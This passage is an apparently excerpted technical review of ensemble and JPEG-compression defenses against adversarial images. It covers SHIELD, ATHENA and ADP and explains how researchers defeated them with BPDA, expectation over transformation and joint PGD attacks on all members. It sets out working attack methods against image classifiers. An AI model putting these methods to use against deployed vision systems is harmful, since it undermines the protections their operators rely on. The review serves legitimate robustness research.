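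SHIELD acknowledged that an attacker with the original network might recreate the retrained ones and attack them one by one. To counter this, each of the nine networks classified the image at each of the nine JPEG qualities, and the 81 results were put to a vote. The paper argued that each network had learned from a different region of the space of images, and that existing attacks could distort an image in only one of those regions, so the other networks would make up for the one under attack. It predicted that the different compression levels would produce "dissimilar" decision boundaries and "highly uncorrelated" verdicts even against a strong perturbation.

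On CIFAR-10, FGSM cut the original network's accuracy from 82.9% to 29.0%, while the ensemble classified 79.6% of the same attacked images correctly. On the traffic signs, the ensemble scored 73.4% and the original network 41.0%. But in these tests the attacker computed the perturbations on the original network alone. Das and colleagues also attacked the retrained networks individually and found that the attacks transferred, though less to networks trained on heavily compressed images. They did not attack several networks at once.

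SHIELD's training method also suggests that its members would be similar. To save time, each network started from the weights of the one trained at the next higher JPEG quality, so the quality-80 network started from the quality-90 weights. The paper's explanation for why this worked was that images at neighboring qualities lie close together, so the decision boundaries would not have to move far. Networks with such similar boundaries are unlikely to stop a joint attack.

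Das and colleagues suggested switching to another combination of qualities if an attacker learned of the scheme. Switching offers little protection, because Cornelius and colleagues later estimated that fewer than ten compression levels produce noticeably different images, so an attacker can prepare for all of them.

### SHIELD and its original test

SHIELD applied the idea to ImageNet with far fewer votes. Das and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-50 v2, a standard 50-layer image classifier, and retrained it separately on images compressed at JPEG quality 20, 40, 60 and 80. The four members decide by majority vote.

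Before passing an image to the members, SHIELD compresses it with stochastic local quantization, which picks one of the four qualities at random for each 8×8 block. A 299×299 image has about 1,400 blocks, so an attacker cannot predict the exact pattern. Compressing some blocks at lower quality removes more of the perturbation, while the higher-quality blocks preserve the content of the picture.

Das and colleagues tested SHIELD on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using FGSM and its iterative version, I-FGSM, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

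| Accuracy | No attack | I-FGSM | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 75.59% | 7.49% | 18.40% |
| Original network with JPEG at quality 20 | 67.72% | 62.43% | 55.81% |
| SHIELD | 72.11% | 65.63% | 59.29% |

Compression accounts for most of this gain. Under I-FGSM, one unmodified network with plain JPEG at quality 20 recovered about 55 of the 58 percentage points that SHIELD recovered. Retraining, voting and random blocks together added about 3 points under attack and 4 on clean images. Extra members also made little difference. Against FGSM, an ensemble of eight retrained networks scored 59.86%, and having each network vote on eight compressed versions of the image raised this only to 60.13%.

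The paper's best-known claim, that the approach eliminates up to 98% of gray-box attacks, is based on a result for plain JPEG rather than the ensemble. Against DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, JPEG at quality 100 restored accuracy to 74.41%, or 98% of the undefended network's clean accuracy, while SHIELD restored 95%. DeepFool's perturbations were about 27 times smaller in ℓ2 than those of I-FGSM and moved the image just past the decision boundary, so even the lightest compression usually moved it back.

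The attacker in the main tests had every weight of the original ResNet-50 v2 but didn't know that a defense existed. They didn't have the retrained members, and their attack didn't account for the compression or the vote. SHIELD's 65.63% and 59.29% therefore measure transfer from a network outside the ensemble.

When Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues published *Shield* at a conference in August 2018, they knew of two ways to attack through JPEG compression and doubted that either would defeat their system. They wrote that it was unclear whether Shin and Song's attack would work against SHIELD's additional randomness, and argued that the other approach, computing gradients as if compression changed nothing, was reasonable only at high JPEG qualities.

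### Computing gradients through JPEG

Rounding blocks the usual attack because, as with a vote, its gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Shin and Song replaced rounding with a curve that stays close to it but has a slope:

round*(x) = round(x) + (x − round(x))³

The slope is 3(x − round(x))², which is zero at whole numbers and rises to 0.75 halfway between them. In the earlier example at quality 60, the highest-frequency coefficient, 30, became 0.38 before rounding. The curve gives 0.05 instead of 0, with a slope of 0.43, so the attacker can see that increasing the coefficient would have an effect. When a coefficient is tiny compared with its step size, the slope is close to zero, and the search mainly changes other frequencies. The other stages of JPEG are already differentiable, so an attacker can treat the compressor and the network as one larger network and run an ordinary gradient attack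 on it.

Athalye and colleagues named their more general method, which uses a smooth approximation only on the backward pass, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If a preprocessing step g changes the image very little, the approximation can be the identity function, which leaves the image unchanged:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at the compressed image g(x)

The attacker compresses the image, computes the network's gradient at the compressed image, and applies that gradient to the uncompressed one. *Obfuscated Gradients* used this method to bypass JPEG compression. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. Some of the paper's other attacks became much weaker or useless when an approximation also replaced the defense on the forward pass. Shin and Song's curve differs from true rounding by at most 0.125, however, so using it on both passes weakens the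 attack only slightly.

*MetaCloak-JPEG* replaces only the rounding step with the identity function in the backward pass. In the brightness channel, this gives nearly the same gradient as ignoring compression, because the decoder's multiplication by Q cancels the encoder's division. The forward pass still uses real compression, so the search still depends on which changes survive it.

Shin and Song also found that a perturbation made for one JPEG quality often failed at others. They attacked a single ResNet-50 behind JPEG compression at different qualities, with an ℓ∞ budget of 9/255 and a fixed target label for each image. To make perturbations that worked at several qualities, they combined the gradients from all those qualities and gave more weight to the ones where the attack was doing badly.

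| Targeted success rate | No compression | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for no compression | 98.3% | 25.5% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Made for quality 75 | 72.3% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 0.7% |
| Made for all four settings | 98.5% | 96.3% | 93.4% | 82.9% |

Transfer was low in the first two rows, but the joint attack still succeeded at all four settings within the same ℓ∞ budget, and its perturbations were only 11–12% larger in ℓ2.

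Against random compression, the attacker can average the gradient over random draws. This method, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), relies on the following identity for a random transformation t of the image:

∇ₓ 𝔼ₜ[ f(t(x)) ] = 𝔼ₜ[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ]

The attacker doesn't have to predict the defender's next random choice, because the perturbation already works for most of them.

### The attack on all four members

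Cornelius and colleagues replaced each part of SHIELD that blocked gradients with a differentiable substitute. Nilaksh Das, *SHIELD*'s first author, co-authored the August 2019 version of their study.

They began with compression, for which they used Shin and Song's approximation. Next they replaced the majority vote with the average of the members' logits. If z₂₀(x) is the list of 1,000 class scores from the quality-20 member, and likewise for the others, the ensemble's probabilities during the search are

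p(x) = softmax( ¼ · [ z₂₀(x) + z₄₀(x) + z₆₀(x) + z₈₀(x) ] )

Raising the target's average score tends to win votes for it. Finally, instead of sampling random patterns of blocks, they averaged over the four qualities. Each step of the search therefore follows a gradient of roughly this form, where L is the loss for the target label t and JPEG*_q is the differentiable approximation at quality q:

g(x) = ¼ · Σ_q ∇ₓ L( p( JPEG*_q(x) ), t ), for q = 20, 40, 60, 80

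PGD then uses g as its gradient.

As in BPDA, the first two replacements let the attacker search on a smooth version of the defense and then test the finished image on the real one. They differ from strict BPDA in also using the smooth version on the forward pass. The average over qualities is a simplified form of EOT. SHIELD picks each block's quality independently, with a one-in-four chance of each. The attacker's average also gives each block each quality a quarter of the time, but it changes all the blocks together. This approximation was close enough for the attack to work, so the huge number of possible block patterns gave little protection.

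The white-box attack reported earlier, which left 17 of 1,000 ImageNet images correctly classified and forced 643 to the attacker's label, used 20 PGD steps at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. Its target was the class to which SHIELD gave the lowest probability for the original image, and so one of the hardest to reach. An earlier version of the study, which averaged over nine qualities and the uncompressed image, left only 2 of 1,000 images correct and forced 994 to the target. An attacker can therefore probably do better than the later result.

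The budget was four times the one in SHIELD's original results table, so comparing 65.63% with 1.7% exaggerates the effect of knowing the defense. The earlier version of the study has a fairer comparison at 16/255. When Cornelius and colleagues allowed for JPEG but computed the perturbations on the original ResNet-50 v2, SHIELD's accuracy was 39.4%. It fell to 0.2% when they computed them on SHIELD's own members.

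The same experiments test the 2017 prediction that the other members would compensate for an attacked member. The table shows accuracy after PGD attacks on different sets of members.

| Perturbation made for | Quality 20 | Quality 40 | Quality 60 | Quality 80 | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 52.9% | 58.0% | 57.5% | 58.6% | 62.8% |
| Quality-20 member | 0.0% | 30.1% | 25.5% | 25.7% | 29.2% |
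| Quality-80 member | 25.1% | 30.7% | 27.5% | 0.1% | 29.0% |
| Members 20, 40 and 60 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| All four members | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

An attack on a single member cut the accuracy of the others roughly in half, and SHIELD as a whole was no more accurate than they were. An attacker without access to one member was almost as successful, since three votes out of four decide the outcome. All four members had started from the same pretrained weights, and researchers later tested an ensemble trained from scratch to measure how much this shared starting point mattered.

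The members did differ in which wrong label they gave. A perturbation made for one member produced the chosen label on another only 1.4% of the time on average. Even so, after an attack on one member alone, SHIELD as a whole output the chosen label for 24% to 31% of the images. The variety probably helped the attacker because the other three members often gave three different wrong labels, which left the attacked member's single vote tied for first place. Unrelated mistakes are better than shared ones, but under this kind of vote they do not restore the right answer.

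Attacking three members together raised the average targeted success rate on the fourth to 29.8%. The rate was 41.9% when the fourth was the quality-80 member but only 8.7% when it was the quality-20 member. Cornelius and colleagues had noticed that perturbations made at light compression transfer poorly to members trained on heavy compression. This happens because JPEG uses larger quantization steps at quality 20, which round to zero much of what survives at quality 80.

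#### Smaller budgets

Neither version of the study attacked SHIELD with full knowledge at the original budget of 4/255, but more recent tests of JPEG suggest it would have done badly there too. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 that classified JPEG-compressed images. Its accuracy was 5.19% at 4/255, 0.24% at 8/255 and 0.01% at 16/255. With learned compressors that fill in realistic detail, which resemble later purification defenses, accuracy was up to 39% at 4/255.

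JPEG can still make an attack harder, even when the attacker accounts for it. *DRIFT* (2026) describes printed-style patches that disrupt AI models controlling robots, and measures success as the relative drop in completed tasks. Compression at quality 50 reduced the attack's success rate to 2%. Including JPEG in the PGD search raised it to 28.7%, still well below the rate without compression. The result is only weak evidence about SHIELD, because a patch attack on a robot is a different problem from changing a whole photograph slightly.

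### The cropping error

While testing SHIELD, Cory Cornelius, the attack study's first author, found that his adversarial images fooled his own implementation but not the one Das and colleagues had released, although both used the same weights and compression settings. The results differed because the released code still cropped each image to its central part during evaluation. This cropping was meant to make the network concentrate on the main object during training, and testers normally turn it off for evaluation.

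The original attacks computed a perturbation for the full image, but the evaluation code cropped off the outer part before passing the image to the members. A perturbation depends on the exact position of each changed pixel, so cropping can weaken it even if no one intends it as a defense. When Cornelius turned the cropping off, his images fooled the released version as well.

Das and colleagues acknowledged the problem. According to the earlier version of the study, they confirmed in correspondence that much of SHIELD's reported robustness came from the crop rather than from the random compression or the retrained networks. The later version says only that cropping contributed significantly. Neither version gives corrected figures for the original attacks, so it is unclear how much of the 65.63% and 59.29% would remain without the crop. If the same code produced the results for plain JPEG,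 those are probably too high as well.

Cropping may also have raised accuracy on clean images. Cornelius and colleagues left it out of the version of SHIELD they attacked, which classified 62.8% of the 1,000 clean test images correctly. Das and colleagues reported 72.11%, though on a different sample, the full validation set. Cropping would not stop attackers for long, because the crop is the same every time and they can include it in their search for adversarial images.

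## SHIELD trained from scratch: what lower weight correlation changed

SHIELD's four members began as copies of one pretrained network, which might explain why a joint attack defeated them so easily. Cornelius and colleagues tested this in 2019 by training four new ResNet-50 v2 networks from scratch, again at JPEG qualities 20, 40, 60 and 80. They called the new ensemble SHIELD-Originative and the original one SHIELD-Derivative. The new members' weights were less correlated, and the attacker succeeded less often in forcing a chosen label. But the attack still removed almost all of the ensemble's accuracy, and the experiment cannot show that the lower correlation caused the drop in forced labels.

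### How similar the weights were

To compare two members, Cornelius and colleagues flattened each layer's weights into a list, normalized the lists, and joined them into one long vector per network. They then computed the cosine similarity of the two vectors. If normalizing a list means scaling it to length 1, the result is the average of the layer-by-layer cosines:

cos(A, B) = (1/L) · Σₗ cos(aₗ, bₗ)

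Here L is the number of layers, and aₗ and bₗ are the weights of layer l in networks A and B. A layer with a few hundred weights then counts as much as one with a million.

The average weight correlation between pairs of members was 0.64 for the Derivative ensemble and 0.42 for the Originative one. Even 0.42 is high for separately trained networks. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained networks on the same CIFAR-10 images from different random starting weights and found that the weight vectors of any two were essentially perpendicular.

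The difference may come from the method of calculation. ResNets contain normalization layers that multiply each channel by a learned scale, and these scales are mostly positive. Two lists of positive numbers have a high cosine even if the networks are otherwise unrelated. If half the parameter lists in a network were scales like these, with an average cosine of 0.84, and the other half had a cosine of zero, the overall figure would be 0.42. Cornelius and colleagues do not say which parameters they included, so this is only a possible explanation.

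### The white-box attack on both ensembles

Cornelius and colleagues ran the white-box attack described earlier against both ensembles, on 1,000 photographs.

| | SHIELD-Derivative | SHIELD-Originative |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight cosine | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy without an attack | 63.3% | 77% |
| Accuracy under attack | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Images given the attacker's label | 64.3% | 48.9% |
| Images given some other wrong label | 34.0% | 48.9% |

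Training from scratch cut the targeted success rate by about a quarter, a difference far too large to come from the choice of images. It made no clear difference against an attacker who needs only some error, of any kind. Under attack, the ensembles classified 17 and 22 of the 1,000 images correctly, a gap small enough to be chance, and each lost about 97% of its original accuracy.

Whether the targeted or untargeted result matters depends on the use. Cornelius and colleagues give the example of a system that authenticates users. The Originative ensemble makes it harder to pass as one particular person, which requires a targeted attack, but an attacker content to pass as any authorized person needs only an untargeted attack.

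A 48.9% success rate would not much hinder even an attacker who needs one particular label, because white-box access lets them test each altered photograph on their own copy of the ensemble before using it. If successes on different photographs are independent, two photographs give a 74% chance that at least one works. An attacker who wanted a more plausible label than the least likely one would probably succeed more often.

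A stronger attack might also narrow the gap. The attack in the earlier version of the study reached 99.4% against the Derivative ensemble, so the 64.3% partly reflects the limits of the later attack, and the same is probably true of the 48.9%. The targets also differed, because each ensemble had its own least likely class for a given photograph, so some of the Originative ensemble's advantage could come from harder targets.

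### Attackers who know some members or none

In the gray-box tests, the attacker still knew about the compression and the vote. When the attacker also knew one Derivative member, accuracy fell to 20.33%, averaged over the four possible choices of member. In the earlier version of the study, which used a different mix of JPEG qualities, it was about 29%. The Originative ensemble's accuracy followed a similar pattern as the number of known members rose from one to four.

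The targeted success rate rose with the number of known members in both ensembles but was clearly lower for the Originative one. Cornelius and colleagues attribute the lower rate to poorer transfer between members with less correlated weights. Judging by the accuracy figures, most members still made a mistake, so poorer transfer seems to have mainly affected which wrong label each member gave.

An attacker without any of the weights has to train substitute models. Cornelius and colleagues imitated this by computing perturbations on Originative members and testing them on the Derivative ensemble.

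| Substitutes attacked together | Accuracy of SHIELD-Derivative | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | – |
| 1 | 30.3% | 0% |
| 2 | 26.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 23.1% | 0% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 0% |

No perturbation produced the chosen label, even with the single-step fast gradient method, which often transfers better than PGD and lowered accuracy further here. The target was again the least likely of 1,000 classes, so these results are weak evidence about easier targets.

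Attacking four substitutes reduced accuracy to 21.4%, almost as low as the 20.33% from attacking one real member, even though the substitutes shared no starting weights with SHIELD's members. A common starting point therefore cannot be the main reason why the members make mistakes on the same images. The attack's loss was designed to produce one particular label, not as many mistakes as possible, so an untargeted attack on the same substitutes would probably have reduced accuracy further.

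The weakest attacker in the study computed perturbations on a ResNet-50 v2 outside the ensemble and did not account for compression. Accuracy fell from 63.3% to 38.1% for the Derivative ensemble and from 77% to 42.3% for the Originative one. The Originative ensemble, whose members are less correlated, therefore kept 55% of its accuracy, while the Derivative ensemble kept 60%. This suggests that less correlated members do not protect against errors in general.

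### What else differed between the ensembles

Cornelius and colleagues attribute the lower targeted success rate to less correlated weights. Training from scratch changed other things at the same time, though.

The Originative ensemble was about 14 percentage points more accurate on clean images than the Derivative ensemble. A more accurate network often gives the true label a bigger lead over the others, which makes a distant target harder to reach. In the linear model described earlier, doubling every member's margin doubles the perturbation the attacker needs, even if correlation stays the same. The reason for the large accuracy gap is also unclear. Das and colleagues had retrained the Derivative members on cropped photographs, but Cornelius and colleagues tested them without the crop, which may have lowered their accuracy.

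The comparison also used only one ensemble of each kind. Testing on 1,000 photographs accounts for chance in the choice of images, but not in training. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) trained 102 classifiers with the same architecture and data, differing only in their random starting weights. It used two of them as an attacker's substitutes, so any difference in how well their perturbations transferred had to come from the starting weights. With a single Originative ensemble, nobody can tell whether the targeted success rate against a second one would have been 49% or 60%.

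The experiment varied the starting weights but used the same four JPEG qualities in both ensembles, so it cannot show whether training on different compression levels helps. Testing that would require an ensemble whose members were all trained from scratch on the same data. Judging by the results of Fort and colleagues, such an ensemble would also have a low weight cosine. If it also held the attacker to about 49%, the different JPEG qualities would have contributed nothing.

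#### Evidence that the starting weights matter

Other studies make it plausible that shared starting weights keep networks alike. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) compared pairs of networks that started from the same ImageNet weights with pairs that started from random weights, training both networks in each pair on the same new task. They measured feature similarity with centered kernel alignment, which scores how similarly two layers respond to the same set of images. For ResNet-50 networks trained on chest X-rays, the score in the first main group of layers was 0.82 for the pretrained pair and 0.009 for the randomly initialized pair. In the last group, the scores were 0.16 and 0.04.

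They also mixed the weights of two networks in varying proportions. Mixtures of two networks that started from the same pretrained weights worked about as well as the originals, which suggests that both had stayed in one low-loss region. Mixtures of two networks trained from random weights performed much worse, even when both had started from the same random weights. The pretrained pair therefore stayed together because of the earlier training, and not merely because of an identical starting point.

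Similar features do not necessarily mean shared adversarial weaknesses, but two other studies examined transfer directly. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) found that perturbations transferred better when networks were fine-tuned than when they were trained independently. It warns that someone could publish a pretrained network and later use it to attack systems that others build from it. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) used eye photographs, chest X-rays and lymph node slides. It found that ImageNet pretraining could greatly increase transfer, even between different architectures, and that the effect was larger where pretraining had improved performance more. Transfer fell considerably when the attacker's network and the target were trained on different data.

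So starting weights and training data can each affect transfer. But the models in the medical study were trained on different images, while SHIELD's members were trained on the same photographs at different JPEG qualities, which is a much smaller difference.

### Why weight cosine can miss similar functions

The order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the order of the network's weights but not the function it computes.

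Suppose a small network has two inputs and two hidden units. One unit outputs max(0, x₁), the other outputs max(0, x₂), and the network's output is twice the first value minus the second. Swapping the units gives these weights:

| | Hidden-layer weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Units swapped | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (−1, 2) |
| Cosine | 0 | −0.8 |

Every perturbation that fools one of the two networks also fools the other, although their weight cosine averages −0.4 over the two layers, which would suggest very different networks. The units in a 64-unit layer can be ordered in about 10⁸⁹ ways, and nothing makes two training runs arrive at the same order. Fort and colleagues note that symmetries like this one let different weights produce the same function. They also found that snapshots from a single training run could be far apart in their weights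 and still give similar predictions.

Networks with a high weight cosine can also behave very differently. If two 50-layer networks are identical except that the last layer's weights have opposite signs, their cosine averaged across layers is 0.96, but they rank the classes in opposite orders.

At the end of their study, Cornelius and colleagues suggest training the members together with a penalty on the cosine between their weights, to make the ensemble more robust. Two networks could satisfy this penalty and still have the same weaknesses, because reordering a network's hidden units can change the cosine without changing what the network computes. Gradient correlation, which Cornelius and colleagues did not measure, avoids this problem because the order of the hidden units does not affect the gradient with respect to the image.

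Weight cosine is still useful for detecting a shared starting point, since fine-tuning usually leaves the units in their original order. The figures of 0.64 and 0.42 probably reflect the members' starting points more than how differently they process an image.

### An experiment that would separate data from starting weights

A proper control would vary the starting weights and the training data independently. This requires four kinds of ensemble, and Cornelius and colleagues built two of them.

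| | All members see the same images | Each member sees its own JPEG quality |
|---|---|---|
| One shared pretrained start | Not tested | SHIELD-Derivative |
| Separate random starts | Not tested | SHIELD-Originative |

Differences along a row would show the effect of the data, and differences down a column would show the effect of the starting weights. In the left-hand column, each member should be trained on a mixture of all four JPEG qualities, because a network trained only on sharp photographs would do badly under SHIELD's random compression for reasons unrelated to diversity.

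Each cell needs several ensembles with similar accuracy on clean images. The attacker should use all the members' gradients, aim for the same label in every cell, and continue until more steps stop helping. The attacker should also run an untargeted attack, because the targeted and untargeted results differed so much in the original comparison.

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, published in September 2026, comes close to this design, but it measures transfer rather than joint attacks. Its 60 detectors cover every combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. The researchers perturbed 2,000 fake images to attack each detector, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and tested the perturbed images on all the other detectors. To isolate a factor, they compared pairs of detectors that shared it with pairs that did not, holding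 the other relevant factors fixed.

Under AutoAttack, sharing the exact network design had the largest effect, raising the success rate by 22.34 percentage points. In an attack built to survive small rotations, shifts and noise, sharing the kind of pretraining raised the success rate by 21.25 points and sharing the training data raised it by 19.03. Different data can therefore reduce transfer about as much as different pretraining. But these training sets contained different kinds of forgery, such as swapped faces in one and wholly synthetic faces in another, so they differed far more than photographs at JPEG qualities 60 and 80 do.

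The deepfake study also shows that an average transfer rate is a poor measure of what a determined attacker can achieve. The average perturbation fooled another detector 7% of the time under AutoAttack and 20% under the other attack. Choosing the best perturbation for each image, using only source detectors that had neither the target's design nor its full training set, gave an average success rate of 64%.

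### Later ensembles trained on transformed images

Other defenses extended SHIELD's idea from JPEG compression to many kinds of image transformation. *BUZz* (2019) gave each network its own two secret transformations, so an attacker's perturbation would reach each network in a different form. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes a version that rejects an image unless all the networks agree, and notes a large loss of accuracy on clean images. Both studies considered attackers who could query the defense but did not know its transformations. A white-box attacker knows them, and replacing a transformation after a leak would probably mean retraining the network that uses it.

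#### ATHENA's own white-box tests

In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) trained up to 72 ensemble members for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained each member on images altered by one transformation, such as a rotation, a blur, added noise or JPEG compression. Against attackers who knew only an undefended network, CIFAR-100 ensembles that mixed several types of transformation had error rates at least 20% lower than those that used only shifts or only rotations.

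Meng and colleagues also tested two white-box attacks, one of them greedy. The greedy attack repeatedly picked a member it had not yet fooled and added a single-step perturbation computed on that member, until it had fooled enough members or reached a limit on distortion. They measured distortion as the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation divided by that of the image. The attack fooled the CIFAR-100 ensemble on 7.4% of images when the limit was 5%, and on 71.8% when it was 27.5%. At the higher limit, it fooled 18 of the 22 members on average.

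The stronger setting took 34 seconds per image, about 170 times as long as an attack on an undefended network, and it visibly distorted the images. Meng and colleagues credit the defense with both effects, but the attack's design may be more responsible. The attack targeted members one at a time and never checked whether later steps had undone its success against a member it had already fooled.

Their other white-box attack did combine all the members' losses, averaging them over random transformations of the image. But these were small rotations, shifts and noise, chosen for simplicity, rather than the transformations the members used. Much of the optimization may therefore have gone toward withstanding changes that the defense never made. Even so, the attack succeeded more often when the attacker knew more of the members.

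#### A joint attack on reversible transformations

Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020) attacked a similar ensemble on MNIST in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* They separated transformations that an attacker can reverse exactly or almost exactly from those that destroy information. Their reversible set had 14 members, trained on flipped, rotated or shifted digits.

This ensemble comes close to the control that is missing for SHIELD. Flipping a digit only rearranges its pixels, so a network trained on flipped digits can learn flipped filters and compute the same function of the original image. Training one network on flipped digits and another on normal ones is therefore much like training both on the same data from different random starts. PGD perturbations made for one network fooled another 59.7% of the time on average, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

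For their joint attack, Liao and colleagues computed a perturbation for each member that still classified the digit correctly, reversed that member's transformation to map the perturbation back onto the original digit, and combined the results. They repeated this up to a distortion limit of 0.3, measured as in ATHENA. The table gives the ensemble's accuracy under majority voting, which was 99.7% without an attack. For the joint attack, it shows accuracy under the most damaging of four ways to combine perturbations.

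| Method for computing perturbations | Distortion, one member attacked | Accuracy, one member attacked | Accuracy, joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | about 0.6 | 16.7–53.8% | 15.3% |
| DeepFool | 0.11–0.16 | 99.2–99.6% | 15.7% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.08–0.15 | 97.8–99.3% | 62.2% |

With PGD, the joint attack did slightly more damage than the best attack on a single member, using about half the distortion. With DeepFool, a perturbation made for one member almost never fooled another, with average transfer rates of 1% to 4%, and left the ensemble's accuracy nearly perfect. Combined perturbations of roughly twice the size reduced that accuracy to 15.7%. The linear model predicts this pattern for members with low gradient correlation.

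Liao and colleagues also tested members trained on irreversible transformations, including blurring, noise and JPEG compression. They attacked these members only with perturbations made for an ordinary network outside the ensemble. Accuracy under PGD was about 50%, somewhat higher than for the reversible members, and increasing the number of members from 14 to 56 made little difference. They concluded that the remaining robustness came mainly from the irreversible transformations, not from combining many models.

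That conclusion fits SHIELD's original results, in which plain compression accounted for most of the gain. The 50% is a transfer result, so it probably overstates the defense's robustness. Liao and colleagues thought a joint attack was impossible because nobody can map a perturbation back through an irreversible transformation. But by then, Shin and Song's approximation and BPDA already let attackers compute gradients through such steps.

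#### A JPEG ensemble that reported 60% accuracy

In 2021, Zhang and Gao published the closest successor to SHIELD, *Countering Adversarial Examples*. They redesigned JPEG's quantization for neural networks and added random noise to the compressed training images. Like Das and colleagues in 2017, they retrained each network from the weights of the network for the next higher quality. The final five-member ensemble consisted of the original network and the networks retrained for qualities 90, 70, 50 and 30.

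When attackers knew the original network but not the defense, iterative FGSM with a budget of 4/255 reduced the ensemble's accuracy only from 66.5% to 64.8%. Zhang and Gao used BPDA to get past the compression in their white-box test. Defenses with a single network kept at most 2% accuracy, while the ensemble kept 60%.

An attacker can approximate each member's preprocessing separately and add up the gradients, so BPDA does not need a single approximation that fits all five preprocessing steps, which Zhang and Gao argue would be hard to find. A single approximation might also work, since the identity function is a reasonable substitute for all five steps. Zhang and Gao do not describe an attack that used the gradients of all five members. Their training method also resembles that of the more correlated SHIELD ensemble, which kept 1.7% accuracy under a joint attack, though at a budget of 16/255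 and with a different network. The 60% therefore more likely reflects a weak attack than a robust ensemble.

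## Members with different predictions, tasks or numerical precision

In SHIELD, the differences between members came from JPEG quality and chance. Three defenses from 2019 and 2020 created such differences deliberately. Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) trains members to favor different wrong labels. Error-correcting output codes give each member a different part of the classification task, and EMPIR combines networks that store numbers at different precisions. Their designers all reported gains against white-box attacks on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the three defenses again in 2020 and got very different results.

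| Defense | Original robust accuracy | Robust accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 48.4% at ε = 0.01 | 0% at ε = 0.01 |
| Error-correcting codes | 57.4% at ε = 0.031 | under 5% at ε = 0.031 |
| EMPIR | 13.55% at ε = 0.1 | 1.5% at ε = 0.031 |

The budgets are ℓ∞ limits on changes to pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1, so 0.031 is about 8/255 and 0.01 is about a third of that.

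### ADP: members that favor different wrong labels

Tianyu Pang and colleagues introduced ADP in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*. They train all K members together, and for an image with true label y they minimize

L = Σₖ −log Fᵏ(y) − α · H(F̄) − β · log V

Fᵏ(y) is the probability that member k assigns to the true label, so the first term is the ordinary training loss summed over the members. F̄ is the average of the members' probabilities, and its entropy, H(F̄) = −Σⱼ F̄(j) log F̄(j), is higher when the average is more spread out. V = det(MᵀM) measures diversity. Each column of M is one member's list of probabilities for the wrong labels, scaled to length 1, so V is the squared volume of the parallelepiped that the columns span. The constants α and β set the weights of the two extra terms.

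For two members, V is 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between their lists. Suppose both assign a 70% probability to "dog" for a photograph of a dog. If both put the other 30% on "cat", their lists are parallel and V is 0. If one puts it on "cat" and the other on "truck", the lists are perpendicular and V is 1.

Older definitions of ensemble diversity also counted disagreement about the true label. That made sense for weak classifiers, which are often wrong anyway, but deep networks classify most images correctly, so making them disagree about the true label would reduce accuracy. Pang and colleagues therefore left the true label out of V. They argued that diversity among the other labels would still help, because an attack has to move the members toward one of those labels, and a perturbation that makes one member predict "cat" is less likely to work on a member that gives "cat" a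 low probability.

The volume term does nothing without the entropy term. V uses lists scaled to length 1, so the members could count as perfectly diverse even if they gave each wrong label a probability of only a billionth. Pang and colleagues prove that without the entropy term (α = 0), the best solution is the same as in ordinary training, with 100% on the true label. The entropy term makes the members leave some probability for the wrong labels, and the volume term divides those labels among them. With three members and ten classes, each member ideally gets three different wrong labels. At α = 2, the value used in the main experiments, their equation gives about 59% for the true label and about 14% for each of the three wrong ones. The division can change from one image to the next, which is why they call the method adaptive.

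However, this loss depends only on the members' outputs on clean training images. It does not directly constrain how those outputs change when an attacker alters the image. Two members could rank different labels second, yet changing the image in the same direction could still lower both members' confidence in the true label.

#### The original test

Pang and colleagues trained three ResNet-20 networks with added entropy and volume terms, then attacked their average with PGD at a budget of 0.01. Robust accuracy was 48.4%, compared with 23.4% for three networks trained without these terms, and accuracy on clean images was slightly higher. Most of the gain came from the entropy term, which alone raised robust accuracy to 43.2%, and the volume term added about 5 points. Pang and colleagues note that the entropy term alone also makes the members more diverse, so these figures do not fully separate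 the effect of diversity from that of less confident predictions.

The PGD attack took ten steps of ε/10 each, so it could move a pixel value by at most ε from its starting point. But PGD starts at a random point within the budget, and a pixel value that starts near one limit may need to move almost 2ε to reach the other. Even if the gradient at a pixel points the same way at every step, the pixel value reaches the limit in that direction only half the time, when it starts on that side of the original value. On average, it ends 0.75ε from the original value.

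This probably explains why the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start, often did more damage than PGD in the original tests, an oddity that Tramèr and colleagues noticed. BIM starts at the original image, so ten steps are just enough to reach the limit.

They were also suspicious because ADP appeared to beat adversarial training, one of the few defenses known to work. At a budget of 0.02, ADP scored 31.0% under BIM and adversarial training scored 27.8%, although adversarial training led under PGD, 32.8% to 30.4%. The number of attacks in the original paper was little reassurance, because BIM, PGD and a version with momentum are so similar that they tend to fail together.

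#### The new attack

Nothing in ADP's loss seemed likely to mask gradients, so Tramèr and colleagues began by letting PGD move farther. They used the trained ensemble and evaluation code that Pang and colleagues had released.

| Attack at ε = 0.01 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
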